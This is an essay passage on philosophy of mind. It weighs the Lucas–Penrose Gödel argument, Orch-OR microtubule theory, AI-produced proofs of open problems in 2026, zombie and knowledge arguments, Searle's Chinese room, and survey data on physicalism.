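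Human mathematicians may also be inconsistent. Alan Turing suggested that the obvious way around Gödel's theorem was to give up hope of consistency, according to *Incompleteness for stably computable formal systems* (2022). Lucas objected that an inconsistent system proves everything, including that 2 and 2 make 5, which people don't believe. The objection works against a system that draws every consequence of its axioms. But people who find a contradiction usually stop and look for the mistake, and a program can do this too.

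*Incompleteness for stably computable formal systems* extends Gödel's theorems to systems that can retract their assertions. It considers the statements that humanity would eventually accept and never retract. Even if computable processes produced all of these statements, the extended theorems would not show that people could see that the corresponding Gödel sentence is true.

The paper also raises a general worry about Penrose's method, which takes the description of any machine and produces a sentence that the machine cannot prove. A computer can follow this method, so the method is an odd way to show that human reasoning is not computable.

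People have blind spots of the same kind. In 1962 the philosopher C. H. Whiteley gave the example "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence." If Lucas asserts it, he contradicts himself. Everyone else can see that it is true, but nobody concludes that Lucas's mind is a fundamentally different kind of thing from theirs.

### Penrose's attempt to avoid the objection

Penrose accepted that mathematicians might follow a sound procedure, one that never leads to a falsehood, without knowing that it was sound. His main conclusion in *Shadows of the Mind* was therefore that they do not find truths by any procedure they could know to be sound. To reach the stronger conclusion that they follow no computable procedure at all, he argued that "the procedures available to the mathematicians ought all to be knowable" (quoted in *Artificial Intelligence is stupid and causal reasoning won't fix it*,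 2020).

He reasoned that mathematicians can break a proof down into steps that anyone can follow. But they can follow each step of a finished proof without knowing how their brains found it. Similarly, a person can check a chess move without being able to describe the process that suggested it, and that process might be too complicated for anyone to follow.

Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, drew attention to a more interesting argument in the same book, which most critics had missed. It does not require anyone to examine a program and see that it is consistent. Penrose asks a mathematician to suppose, "My methods are the same as F." The reasoning then goes:

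- I know that my methods are sound, so on this supposition F is sound.
- F combined with the statement "my methods are the same as F" is then sound too. Call the combined system F*.
- Because F* is sound, its Gödel sentence is true.
- I have just established that sentence by using my own methods and the supposition, which together are only F*. But F* cannot prove its own Gödel sentence.

Penrose concluded that the supposition must be false, whatever F is.

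Chalmers traced the problem to the premise that the mathematician knows her own methods to be sound. A simpler case shows how this premise can lead to a contradiction. Suppose I know that all my reasoning is sound, and consider the sentence "I will never establish this sentence by sound reasoning." If I established it, it would be true, so I would not have established it. I therefore never establish it, which makes the sentence true. But I have now established it by sound reasoning, which is a contradiction. The argument assumes nothing about computers, so it also applies to an immaterial soul that is certain of its own soundness.

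Later logicians have tried to state Penrose's argument precisely enough to test it. *Penrose New Argument and Paradox* found that no consistent theory can formalise it straightforwardly. The argument works with a modified notion of proof, but only because of a feature of the theory that the paper calls pathological. This does not rule out a better version, but after 30 years nobody has produced one that logicians generally accept.

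### Gödel's more careful conclusion

Gödel himself drew a weaker conclusion in a 1951 lecture. According to Kossak, he argued that either no algorithm can capture the human mathematical mind, or some mathematical problems are absolutely undecidable, meaning that no human could ever settle them.

Suppose some consistent program can prove exactly what idealised human mathematicians could prove with unlimited time and paper. The program has a Gödel sentence, which is true but which it cannot prove, so the mathematicians cannot prove it either. Anyone who rejects this conclusion has to deny that any program matches the mathematicians.

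Gödel thought that human reason could in principle answer every mathematical question it posed, so he believed that the mind surpasses every machine. He also believed that minds are distinct from matter. But he did not think that his theorem proved either belief.

In *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I*, Koellner (2018) examined what Gödel's incompleteness theorem can establish about the mind. He used "mechanized" in a narrow sense, to mean that an idealised human mind and some idealised finite machine would produce the same mathematics. Gödel had argued that either the mind can't be mechanized in this sense or there are mathematical truths it can never prove. Koellner showed that, once the assumptions are explicit, this either-or statement is provable but neither half of it is. In *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II* (2018), he reached a similar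 result for a system called DTK, which has the more flexible notions of truth and provability that Penrose's later argument needs.

A physicalist can easily accept Gödel's conclusion. If brains are finite physical organs, it is not surprising that they could never reach some mathematical truths.

### Quantum collapse inside neurons

Penrose was convinced that human understanding is not computable, so he looked for physics that is not computable either. Existing quantum theory was not what he needed, because a digital computer can calculate its probabilities, although sometimes very slowly. The quantum computers that companies now build can solve some problems faster than ordinary computers, but they cannot solve any problem that an ordinary computer with unlimited time and memory could not.

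A process can follow exact laws and still not be computable. One of Penrose's examples uses floor tiles. No program can decide, for every possible set of tile shapes, whether copies of them could cover an infinite floor without gaps or overlaps. Penrose imagines a toy universe that goes through these sets one after another, with each next state depending on whether the current set can cover the floor. This universe would follow exact laws, but no computer could predict it. Penrose suspects that our own universe has a law of this general kind.

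He looked for it in quantum collapse. A quantum object can be in a superposition, a combination of two states such as being in one place and being in another, but people only ever observe a single outcome. Penrose proposed that gravity causes the change from many possibilities to one. Each arrangement of mass would curve space and time differently, and he thinks that a combination of two different curvatures is unstable. It should last for roughly:

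> τ ≈ ħ / E_G

Here ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π, and E_G measures how much the two arrangements of mass differ gravitationally. A single neutron could remain in two places for millions of years, but a visible speck of dust would collapse into one place almost at once.

Stuart Hameroff, an anaesthetist at the University of Arizona, suggested that this might happen in the brain's microtubules, hollow protein tubes about 25 nanometres wide that stiffen cells and serve as tracks for moving materials around. He and Penrose developed the theory of *orchestrated objective reduction* in the 1990s. They proposed that the tubulin proteins in these tubes enter a shared superposition, that each collapse is a moment of conscious experience, and that its outcome is neither random nor computable and influences how neurons fire.

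Hameroff and Penrose linked the collapses to brain rhythms of about 40 cycles per second, which gives a τ of 25 milliseconds. With that τ, the formula gives an E_G of about 4 × 10⁻³³ joules, which they estimated corresponds to about 2 × 10¹⁰ tubulins spread over many neurons. The typical thermal energy of a molecule at body temperature is about a trillion times this E_G.

Even if all of this happened, the theory would not yet explain mathematical insight. Penrose has no equation for the non-computable part of the collapse, and the theory does not explain why the collapse would lead a mathematician to believe true statements more often than false ones. If the outcomes departed from the Born rule's probabilities, the theory would also require the kind of change to quantum theory that Carroll asks dualists to write down.

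### How long a superposition could survive

Particles in the environment destroy a superposition by interacting with it, a process called decoherence. In 2000 the physicist Max Tegmark calculated that this should take about 10⁻²⁰ seconds for a neuron in a superposition of firing and not firing, and about 10⁻¹³ seconds for a disturbance travelling along a microtubule.

Scott Hagan, Hameroff and Jack Tuszynski replied in 2002 that Tegmark had tested a different theory. He had assumed that the two superposed states were about 24 nanometres apart, whereas Penrose and Hameroff's theory required a separation closer to the size of an atomic nucleus. After correcting this and other details, they calculated that the superposition would last between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴ seconds. They argued that it could last longer if ordered water and a gel of protein filaments shielded the microtubules.

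| Situation | Time in seconds |
|---|---|
| Tegmark, neuron | 10⁻²⁰ |
| Tegmark, microtubule | 10⁻¹³ |
| Hagan and colleagues, corrected model | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ |
| Hagan and colleagues, with extra shielding | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ |
| Needed for a 25-millisecond collapse | 2.5 × 10⁻² |

The corrected model still falls short by a factor of at least 250, so the theory depends on the shielding. Hagan and his colleagues gave reasons why the shielding might work, but they did not measure it in a living cell. Tegmark's figure of 10⁻¹³ seconds is a weaker refutation than popular accounts suggest, but the theory's proponents still have to show that a warm cell can protect an enormous number of proteins at once.

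Physicists have also tested outside the brain whether gravity causes quantum states to collapse. In Lajos Diósi's version of this idea, collapse makes charged particles jitter and give off faint radiation. In 2021 Sandro Donadi and colleagues reported that a germanium detector under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy had detected too little radiation for the simplest form of Diósi's version to be correct. Penrose does not think his own version produces such radiation, so the experiment did not test it.

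### Microtubules and anaesthesia

If consciousness depends on microtubules, anaesthetics might work by interfering with them. The philosophers Rick Grush and Patricia Churchland objected in 1995 that colchicine, a drug for gout, breaks up microtubules without making patients unconscious. Penrose and Hameroff called these arguments "highly misleading", and Hameroff answered that very little colchicine gets into the brain.

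In 2024, Sana Khan, Michael Wiest and their colleagues at Wellesley College tried the opposite approach, using epothilone B, a drug that enters the brain and makes microtubules more stable. They gave it to male rats and then exposed them to air containing 4 per cent isoflurane, a common anaesthetic gas. They timed how long each rat took to lose its righting reflex, the ability to turn over when placed on its back. The drug delayed this by an average of 69 seconds, a large effect of 1.9 standard deviations.

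Wiest takes the result as support for the quantum theory, which had predicted its direction. But neurons need microtubules for ordinary work, such as carrying supplies to synapses, so a drug that stabilises them could change how neurons respond to isoflurane without any quantum effect. The drug might also have changed how quickly the rats breathed in the gas or how well their muscles worked. The experiment is reasonable evidence that microtubules affect sensitivity to isoflurane, but very weak evidence that they contain superpositions.

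Other laboratories have looked for quantum behaviour in the proteins themselves. In 2023 Aarat Kalra and colleagues found that energy from ultraviolet light spread about 6.6 nanometres through microtubules in a test tube, further than the standard theory of energy transfer predicted, and that the anaesthetics isoflurane and etomidate reduced the distance. In 2024 Nathan Babcock and colleagues reported that tubulin re-emitted about 18 per cent of ultraviolet light when assembled into microtubules, compared with about 11 per cent when unassembled. They attributed the increase to superradiance, a quantum effect in which many molecules emit light together.

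Both experiments used purified proteins and an ultraviolet lamp or laser. Such proteins emit light for only nanoseconds, whereas the theory requires superpositions of mass that last millions of times longer. Etomidate's effect on microtubules is also not a good guide to how it causes unconsciousness. Rachel Jurd and colleagues found in 2003 that changing one amino acid in a receptor on the surface of neurons made mice much less sensitive to etomidate, which suggests that this receptor is the drug's main target.

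Wiest argued in a 2025 review that the evidence as a whole now favours a quantum state in microtubules as the basis of consciousness. A more persuasive test would detect such a state in living neurons, show that it lasts for milliseconds, and show that anaesthetics end it at the doses that make people unconscious. Even that result would not show that the state's collapse is non-computable, and nobody has described an experiment that could.

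### A physical theory with a different lesson for engineers

Penrose's theory is physical, so if it were confirmed, it would count against Aquinas and Egnor's view that the intellect is immaterial. It would give a physical explanation for the insight that they attribute to the soul.

If human intelligence depends on quantum collapse, adding more processors could never close the gap between computers and people, and today's quantum computers would not help either. Engineers would have to build a device that used the collapse, perhaps from laboratory-grown tubulin or another material.

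Unlike Searle, Penrose holds that a computer could not even imitate everything a mathematician does, so what computers achieve in mathematics bears directly on his view.

### What AI systems had proved by late 2026

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a solution to one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. For about 90 years, nobody had known whether a smooth flow could develop a singularity, a point where quantities such as speed become infinite, within a finite time. An internal OpenAI system proved that it can. OpenAI also released a version of the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. The system took 88 hours, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026).

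A month later the company released 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems. In *Open No More*, Fortnow (2026) wrote that if the proofs held up, theoretical computer science had progressed more in a day than in the previous three decades. He added that the AI had solved fewer than 10 per cent of the problems it was given.

The Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture shows in more detail what kind of thinking such a proof requires. The computer scientists Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis posed it in 2009 while studying when quantum computers can beat ordinary ones. It concerns formulas whose inputs are switches that are either off (0) or on (1), and whose value always lies between 0 and 1. PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) gives this example:

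> f = 0.1 + 0.5x₄ + 0.2x₁x₂ + 0.1x₃

The influence of a switch is the squared change in f when someone flips it, averaged over all the settings. Flipping switch 4 always changes f by 0.5, so its influence is 0.25. Flipping switch 1 changes f by 0.2 when switch 2 is on and has no effect otherwise, so its influence is 0.02. The conjecture is that at least one switch must have a substantial influence, however many switches there are, as long as f varies enough and no term multiplies too many switches together. If it is true, an ordinary computer can predict a quantum computer's answer to a yes-or-no question about most random inputs by reading the most influential switches one after another.

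The startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) ran a research system on a non-public Anthropic model. The system had a complete proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture on the third day, and Lean accepted it. PSI says the proof builds on ideas from several mathematicians, including Shachar Lovett, Jiapeng Zhang and David Reimer. Blanc, Docter and colleagues (2026), in *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture*, then wrote an explanation that people can follow, organised around four main steps. Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, was disappointed that people had not proved it first and thought they very probably would have with a few more years.

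On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how closely the prime numbers follow a simple statistical pattern. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof, which takes up 17 million lines of code. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge guided the search and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. On 23 November Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that VP ≠ VNP. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, calls this conjecture a central algebraic relative of P ≠ NP, the best-known open problem in computer science.

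These results refute the forecast that digital computers could not find deep and original proofs, or would need many more years to do so. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that a week before the proof, forecasters still expected the Riemann hypothesis to be proved in 2035.

They also weaken Menuge's claim that machines only recombine existing ideas. One of the proofs from October settled the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find approximate solutions to certain problems. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, complained that the paper was almost unreadable but said that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code", in messages quoted in Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026). Human mathematicians supplied the problems, the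 earlier theorems and, in Alpöge's case, much of the direction, but most human mathematicians rely on teachers and colleagues in the same way.

### Why Gödel's theorem never ruled these proofs out

None of these successes refutes Lucas and Penrose's logical argument. Gödel's theorem concerns statements that a formal system cannot prove. When Lean accepts a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the hypothesis is provable in Lean's formal system, so the theorem doesn't prevent a machine from finding the proof. A very simple program that wrote out every possible proof in turn would eventually have reached it.

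A program that tried every possible text would eventually find any proof that exists, but in practice it could not find a long one this way. With 50 symbols, there are about 10¹⁷⁰ different texts only 100 characters long. Finding a long proof therefore requires good judgement about which ideas to pursue. Many people would have called this insight, and computers now have enough of it to solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for generations. Penrose's argument, however, was about a different ability, that of seeing that a system of reasoning can be trusted.

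Discussing the Lean check of the Riemann proof in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, Aaronson (2026) noted that bugs in Lean had in the past allowed proofs that 0 = 1, and that experts were not certain its underlying logic was sound. The Lean and Mathlib communities responded to such worries by using several independent checkers. Two of these have been proved never to accept a false proof, but the proof of that assumes set theory. By Gödel's second theorem, set theory cannot prove its own consistency, so mathematicians have to trust it for other reasons, such as a century of use without a known contradiction, and a computer could weigh the same evidence.

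To support Penrose, mathematicians would have to show that they can do something computers can't. One possibility is choosing new axioms that do not follow from the old ones, which they sometimes do because the axioms seem natural or have fruitful consequences. If people kept choosing axioms that later work supported, while computers with the same information did no better than chance, that would be evidence of the ability Penrose describes. Fortnow pointed out that none of the October results brought anyone closer to settling whether P equals NP, but this does not support Penrose, because human mathematicians have not settled it either.

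## Whether consciousness, if non-physical, does any of the thinking

Penrose thinks that mathematical understanding requires consciousness and that computers have neither. Chalmers treats the two as separate, and the best-known modern arguments against physicalism concern only conscious experience. If those arguments succeed, humans have a non-physical part, but it may do none of the thinking.

### Easy and hard problems

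In *Facing Up to the Problem of Consciousness*, Chalmers (1995) counted explaining attention and the integration of information among his "easy problems". They are easy only by comparison, and he guessed that working out the details would take a century or two.

Chalmers calls these problems easy because each is about how a system performs some function, so describing a mechanism that performs it solves the problem. Biologists explained the gene by discovering that DNA stores hereditary information and passes it on. Anyone who accepted this and still asked what made DNA a gene would have misunderstood the word. Chalmers says learning, memory and language can be explained in the same way, and these make up most of what "cognition" refers to in this subject.

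The *hard problem* is why the brain's processing comes with experience. Even if neuroscientists could explain how the visual system tells red from green and how a person comes to say "red", someone could still reasonably ask why seeing red feels like anything. In Bernard Baars's global workspace theory, the brain makes some information available to many specialised processes at once. Chalmers argued that this might explain why we can report that information and act on it, but not why we experience it. Some dualists think the question has no answer. Whittenberger (2026), in *Brain-Dependent Dualism*, holds that neurons wired in a certain way produce consciousness as a brute fact, and that the mind ends when the brain dies.

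### The zombie argument

A zombie is an exact physical copy of a person with no experience. The argument runs:

- Zombies are conceivable.
- Whatever is conceivable is possible.
- Zombies are therefore possible.
- If zombies are possible, physicalism is false.

Kripke explained the last step by imagining that God had created the whole physical universe. If God had to do something more to make people conscious, consciousness is an addition to the physical facts. Physicalists must say God had nothing more to do. Dualists can agree that no zombie could exist in our world, because they may think that laws of nature connect brains with experiences. They claim only that a world without those laws is possible.

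"Conceivable" needs a strict meaning, because people can entertain ideas that are impossible. Someone who understands what a circle's circumference and diameter are might still suppose that one divided by the other is a ratio of two whole numbers, which mathematicians have proved false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Zombies* therefore counts something as conceivable only if reasoning alone cannot rule it out.

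To show that zombies pass this test, Chalmers imagines tiny people doing the work of your neurons, each using a phone to send and receive one neuron's signals. It seems an open question whether this system would be conscious. If the question is open, it is hard to see why replacing the tiny people with neurons should settle it by logic alone.

Daniel Dennett replied that people who claim to conceive of zombies have not imagined them thoroughly. He thought consciousness was a large collection of abilities to handle information, so a creature with all those abilities would be conscious. Stoljar objects more cautiously that we probably don't know all the relevant physical facts, so we cannot tell whether they rule zombies out.

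Many physicalists accept that zombies are conceivable but deny that this makes them possible. Nobody could have worked out by reasoning alone that water is H₂O. Yet if water is H₂O, no possible world contains H₂O but no water. Pain might be a brain state in the same way, even though our concepts of the two are quite different. Chalmers replies that people who seem to imagine H₂O without water are imagining something possible, such as a world with a different liquid in its lakes, and describing it wrongly. He concludes that either the zombie argument works or physics leaves out the inner nature of matter.

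Keith Frankish responded to the zombie argument with "anti-zombies", copies of us whose physical features alone make them conscious. If these are conceivable too, the same reasoning implies that they are possible. But zombies and anti-zombies cannot both be possible, because the same physical facts would have to be both enough and not enough for consciousness. Chalmers answers that anti-zombies are not conceivable. Each side then relies on its own sense of what is conceivable, which is weak evidence about what the world contains. Physicalists can resist the argument, but they have not explained why brain activity feels like anything.

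### What Mary learns

Frank Jackson's knowledge argument of 1982 starts from what a scientist could know. Mary has spent her life in a black-and-white room, learning from a black-and-white screen. She knows every physical fact about colour vision, including how light from the sky leads someone's vocal cords to produce the words "The sky is blue". Then she leaves the room and sees colours. Jackson argued:

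- Before leaving, Mary knew all the physical facts about human colour vision.
- On leaving, she learns a further fact, which is what it is like to see colours.
- Some facts about colour vision are therefore not physical.

In a survey described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Qualia*, 82 per cent of respondents said that Mary, while in the room, would not know what it is like to see red. Physicalists disagree about what she gains by leaving.

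| What Mary gains | Who holds this | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, because she could already work out what red looks like | Daniel Dennett | Few people find it believable |
| The ability to imagine, remember and recognise red | David Lewis, Laurence Nemirow | A person can have the ability to imagine a shade without knowing what it is like |
| Direct acquaintance with red, but no new fact | Earl Conee | Acquaintance seems to bring factual knowledge with it |
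| A new way of knowing a fact she already knew | Most physicalists | Chalmers doubts that physics could explain this way of knowing |

Conee's example of Martha illustrates the difficulty for Lewis. Martha has never seen cherry red, but somebody tells her that it lies midway between two shades she knows, and she visualises colours so well that she could imagine it at once. Until she does, she has the ability to imagine cherry red but does not know what it is like.

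The most popular reply is that Mary gains knowledge without learning a new fact. Suppose John is in Amsterdam, has forgotten who he is, and thinks he is in Venice. He may know that John is in Amsterdam and still be surprised to discover "I am in Amsterdam". The fact is the same, but he now knows it in another way. Similarly, Mary may have already known all about the brain state that is seeing red, and now know it by being in that state. This reply seems the best of the four because it accepts that Mary learns something and explains why that need not refute physicalism.

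Even if Jackson was right, Mary's new knowledge would not show that intelligence has a non-physical source. In his story, physical facts already explain how people come to talk about colours. When Mary steps outside and says "So that's what red is like", a scientist who knew only the physical facts could explain those words too. Jackson accepted this at the time, as his paper's title, "Epiphenomenal Qualia", reflects.

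### What a zombie could do

A zombie copy of a mathematician would write the same proof and defend it against the same critics. The zombie argument also requires that physical causes fully explain the zombie's behaviour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that physicalists would have no reason to worry about a creature whose behaviour physics could not explain. Anyone who uses the argument therefore grants that purely physical processes could be enough for everything an intelligent person does.

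Descartes could not have accepted this, because he thought that a human body without a mind might go on breathing and digesting, and might even walk or sing absent-mindedly, but could not behave in distinctively human ways. In 1931 the philosopher G. F. Stout likewise found it incredible that human bodies would have built bridges, written books and argued about materialism if nobody had ever experienced anything. People who share Stout's reaction have a reason to reject the zombie argument, so they cannot also use it to show that machines cannot think.

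Someone who believes that a world of zombies is possible may still believe that experience affects the brain in our world. The second belief is a claim about how human brains work, and the zombie argument gives no evidence for it.

### Would a working copy be conscious?

Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, goes further and argues that a silicon copy of a brain would have experiences like ours. ("Qualia" are the felt qualities of experience.) He imagines replacing his neurons one at a time with chips that respond to incoming signals exactly as the neurons did, so his behaviour never changes. If the resulting robot, with no neurons left, feels nothing, his experience must have either vanished suddenly or faded along the way.

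If consciousness vanished suddenly, replacing a single neuron must have turned off a whole field of vivid experience. Surgeons could then turn that experience on and off by swapping the neuron and its chip. Chalmers finds this very unlikely, because no known fundamental law has a break of this kind.

If experience faded, someone halfway through the process would have weak experiences. Chalmers calls him Joe and puts him at a noisy basketball game, where he sees the players' bright red shirts as washed-out pink and hears the crowd as a distant rumble. But his brain works as Chalmers's did, so he praises the vivid colours and complains about the noise, and believes what he says. Joe is rational and attentive, yet wrong about almost everything he is experiencing. Chalmers thinks this is also unlikely, and concludes that experience neither fades nor vanishes.

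He presents this as an argument from plausibility, not a proof. Ned Block objects that something is wrong with Joe, since his ability to observe his own experience is failing badly. Calling Joe healthy because his chips send the right signals assumes that only the signals matter.

Mogensen (2025), in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, offers another reply. Suppose an experience is a pattern of activity across a whole brain, and that only living tissue counts as a brain. As chips replace neurons, the pattern stays the same, but it gradually becomes unclear whether it is still occurring in a brain. Halfway through, it is neither definitely true nor definitely false that Joe is having the original vivid experience, and he is definitely not having a dimmer one. So he is never mistaken about a faded experience. This reply works only if consciousness depends on living tissue, which is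 the point in dispute, but it shows that the argument cannot by itself establish that consciousness doesn't depend on living tissue.

Chalmers's conclusion is compatible with his dualism, because he thinks that laws of nature connect experience with a system's organisation, whatever the system is made of. His conclusion applies to a machine that reproduces the brain's organisation in fine detail. A language model does not do this, so the argument gives little reason to think that language models are conscious.

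### If experience does nothing, why do we talk about it?

A zombie also says that it is conscious, describes the taste of coffee, and may write books against physicalism. Physical causes fully explain what it says, and if our brains obey the same physical laws, the same causes explain what we say. Chalmers would then have written his books about consciousness even if he had never been conscious.

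In *The Zombie Argument for Physicalism (Contra Panpsychism)*, Carroll argues that non-physicalists must either change the Core Theory and provide the new equations, or leave it alone. For those who leave it alone, he compares a purely physical world with one that behaves identically but is fundamentally mental. In both worlds, the same particles obeying the same equations make people say "I have conscious experience". People would make this claim whether or not non-physical experiences existed, so Carroll concludes that it is no evidence for them. He acknowledges that Katalin Balog, Frankish and others had made similar arguments, and that he is not explaining how consciousness works.

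Chalmers answers that we know our experiences by acquaintance, not by inferring them from their effects. Being in pain justifies a person's belief that they are in pain, so the person knows it, while the zombie, who forms the same belief for the same physical reasons, is wrong. This is a fair reply to Carroll's point about evidence, since people don't learn that they are in pain by observing their own complaints. But it leaves those complaints without any connection to the pain.

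Robert Kirk raises a related difficulty. People attend to their experiences, compare them and remember them. Deciding whether today's coffee tastes better than yesterday's, for example, involves storing and retrieving information. Experiences with no effects cannot do either, so the brain must do both exactly as a zombie's brain would. If Kirk is right, such experiences contribute nothing even to thinking about experience, let alone to mathematics.

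### Two ways of giving experience a role

A property dualist can avoid this result by adopting interactionism, the view that experiences change what neurons do. The mathematician's feeling that a lemma looks promising might then help her find the proof. This is the only version of property dualism on which something non-physical clearly does some of the thinking, but it faces the same objections as the view that a soul interacts with the brain. Even if true, it need not rule out intelligent machines. If a law of nature produces experience wherever the right organisation exists, a machine with that organisation might have both the experience and whatever help it provides.

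*Russellian monism* gives experience a role without changing physics. Physics describes what matter does. An electron's charge, for example, is defined by how the electron attracts and repels other things. Bertrand Russell suggested in 1927 that physics leaves out what matter is in itself. On one version of the view, matter is in itself experience, or something simpler that makes up experience when suitably arranged. Experience then adds no extra force, because it is the inner nature of the things that exert the known forces.

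This is an elegant answer to the problem of causation, but nobody knows how the inner natures of countless particles would combine into one person's experience of a headache. Nor does anyone know why the inner natures in our world would produce experience when others that behaved the same way would not.

On the Russellian view, experience also doesn't explain intelligence in particular. Carroll compares two tables that are identical except that one is wood and the other iron, each with a coffee cup on it. The iron does hold up its cup, but the fact that the table is iron doesn't help explain why the cup stays up, since wood would hold it up just as well. A Russellian can fairly insist that experience moves the mathematician's hand. But if matter with the same structure and a different inner nature would have written the same proof, the structure explains her ability to write it.

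Ohmura and Kuniyoshi (2025), in *Avoiding Epiphenomenalism in Theories of Consciousness*, look for a causal role for the mind in feedback. They start from the point that physics does not specify which events are causes. In their model, the state of a whole system controls its parts through feedback, and they count this control as mental causation. Described in purely physical terms, the system still does exactly what physical laws determine. They do not claim to explain how experience feels. Engineers could in principle build a system with this kind of mental causation.

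### Searle's Chinese room

Some of the best-known doubts about machine minds come from people who think the mind is entirely biological. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) was responding to programs that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, receives it burned to a crisp and storms out without paying. People say he didn't eat it, although the story doesn't include that detail, and Roger Schank's program at Yale could give the same answer.

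Searle imagined himself in a locked room with a story and questions in Chinese, which he cannot read. A rule book in English tells him which Chinese symbols to send out in response to the ones he receives, identifying them only by shape. By following the rules, he gives answers as convincing as a native speaker's without understanding a word. Since a computer running the program would do only what he does, Searle concluded that running a program is never enough for understanding.

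The usual answer is that Searle is only one part of the system, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle replied that he could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. The system would then be entirely inside him, and he still would not understand Chinese. But Searle's not understanding Chinese does not prove that nothing in the room understands it. David Cole imagined that each of his own neurons was conscious and understood no English. The neurons might find it absurd that together they produced someone who did, but they would be wrong.

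Others suggested putting the computer in a robot with a camera and limbs, or programming it to simulate every synapse in a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle answered that the camera would only send him more symbols. In response to the brain simulation, he imagined a man opening and closing valves in a network of water pipes, with one connection for each synapse. The system would produce the right answers, but he thought neither the man nor the pipes would understand them.

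Searle's argument is not about performance, since it assumes perfect answers, and he says that he has no objection to using computers as tools for studying the mind. Asked whether a machine could think, he said "obviously, yes", because we are such machines. His positive view, which he called *biological naturalism*, holds that brain processes cause mental states, and that an artefact could have mental states only if its causal powers were equal to the brain's. He did not say which powers those are. The philosopher Jerry Fodor complained that it is hard to see why being made of hydrocarbons should help a thought about a tree to be about a tree.

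Searle's later writings linked understanding closely to consciousness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* notes that someone who separates the two could hold that a program creates understanding but not consciousness. Searle also compared a simulated mind to a simulated storm, which leaves nobody wet. This comparison works better for experience than for reasoning. A reader commenting on *Contra Anil Seth on AI Consciousness* observed that a simulated calculator really does add. Likewise, a proof from a simulated mathematician is still a proof, whether or not anything understood it.

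### Seth on life and consciousness

The neuroscientist Anil Seth, a leading defender of biological naturalism, argues in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025) that computation may not be enough for consciousness, which he thinks depends on our being living organisms. He does not extend this argument to intelligence. In *The Mythology Of Conscious AI* (2026), he says that existing AI systems are "arguably already intelligent, at least in some ways" and "will surely get smarter still".

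Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, accepts that biological naturalism deserves study but argues that most of the properties Seth discusses may not be unique to living things. If so, engineers might be able to give them to a machine. According to the blog post *On Anil Seth's "Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism"*, Seth allows for this, since he is open to consciousness in an AI that is "in some relevant sense alive".

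The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith defends a version that bears more directly on what machines can do. According to teaching slides from Sorbonne Université, he doubts that silicon could do everything neurons do, because the brain's activity consists of ions crossing membranes, cells using glucose and chemicals carrying signals. He does not think that two systems doing exactly the same things, inside and out, could differ in whether they are conscious. If he is right about silicon, nobody could carry out the neuron-by-neuron replacement that Chalmers imagines. But a machine does not have to copy a brain's inner workings to solve the same problems. A pocket calculator, for example, does sums without copying how a brain does them.

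Doubts about machine experience also come from people who reject physicalism. In *Position*, Bekkers and Ciaunica (2026) hold that experience is fundamental and that only living bodies are subjects of it. They imagine an AI that imitates human emotion perfectly and begs people not to unplug it. They accept that a machine might behave this way but deny that it would be afraid.

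## How far philosophers and neuroscientists agree

A large minority of philosophers reject physicalism, as Bekkers and Ciaunica do. The best figures come from a survey that PhilPapers, an online index of philosophical research, ran in late 2020. According to its *Survey Results*, 51.9 per cent of the 1,733 philosophers who answered a question about the mind accepted or leaned towards physicalism, and 32.1 per cent accepted or leaned towards non-physicalism. Most of the others were undecided, preferred a different view or found the question unclear.

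A consensus is normally a view that nearly all the relevant experts accept. Philosophers rarely reach one, even on questions that seem easy. In the same survey, only 79.5 per cent favoured the view that a world exists outside our minds and we can know about it. Scientific realism, roughly the view that successful scientific theories are close to the truth, had 72.4 per cent support, and atheism had 66.9 per cent. Physicalism had less support than any of these, so it is a narrow majority view among philosophers and not a consensus.

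### How steady the philosophers' majority is

The organisers invited 7,685 philosophers, most of them in English-speaking countries, and 23 per cent completed the survey. Women and historians of philosophy replied less often than others, so the organisers also calculated figures corrected for gender and specialism. Among all respondents, including those who skipped the question, the correction lowered the share of physicalists from 50.4 to 48.5 per cent and left non-physicalists at about 31 per cent. Slightly less than half the profession may therefore be physicalist, though physicalists still far outnumber non-physicalists.

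Among comparable respondents, support for physicalism changed too little between the two PhilPapers surveys to indicate a trend in either direction. The first survey, in 2009, found a higher overall share than the later one, 56.5 per cent, but its organisers approached only 99 departments, most of them highly ranked. Across similar departments, physicalism rose from 56.5 to 57.4 per cent between the surveys, and non-physicalism fell from 27.1 to 25.8 per cent. Among philosophers who answered both times, physicalism fell from 61.1 to 59.3 per cent.

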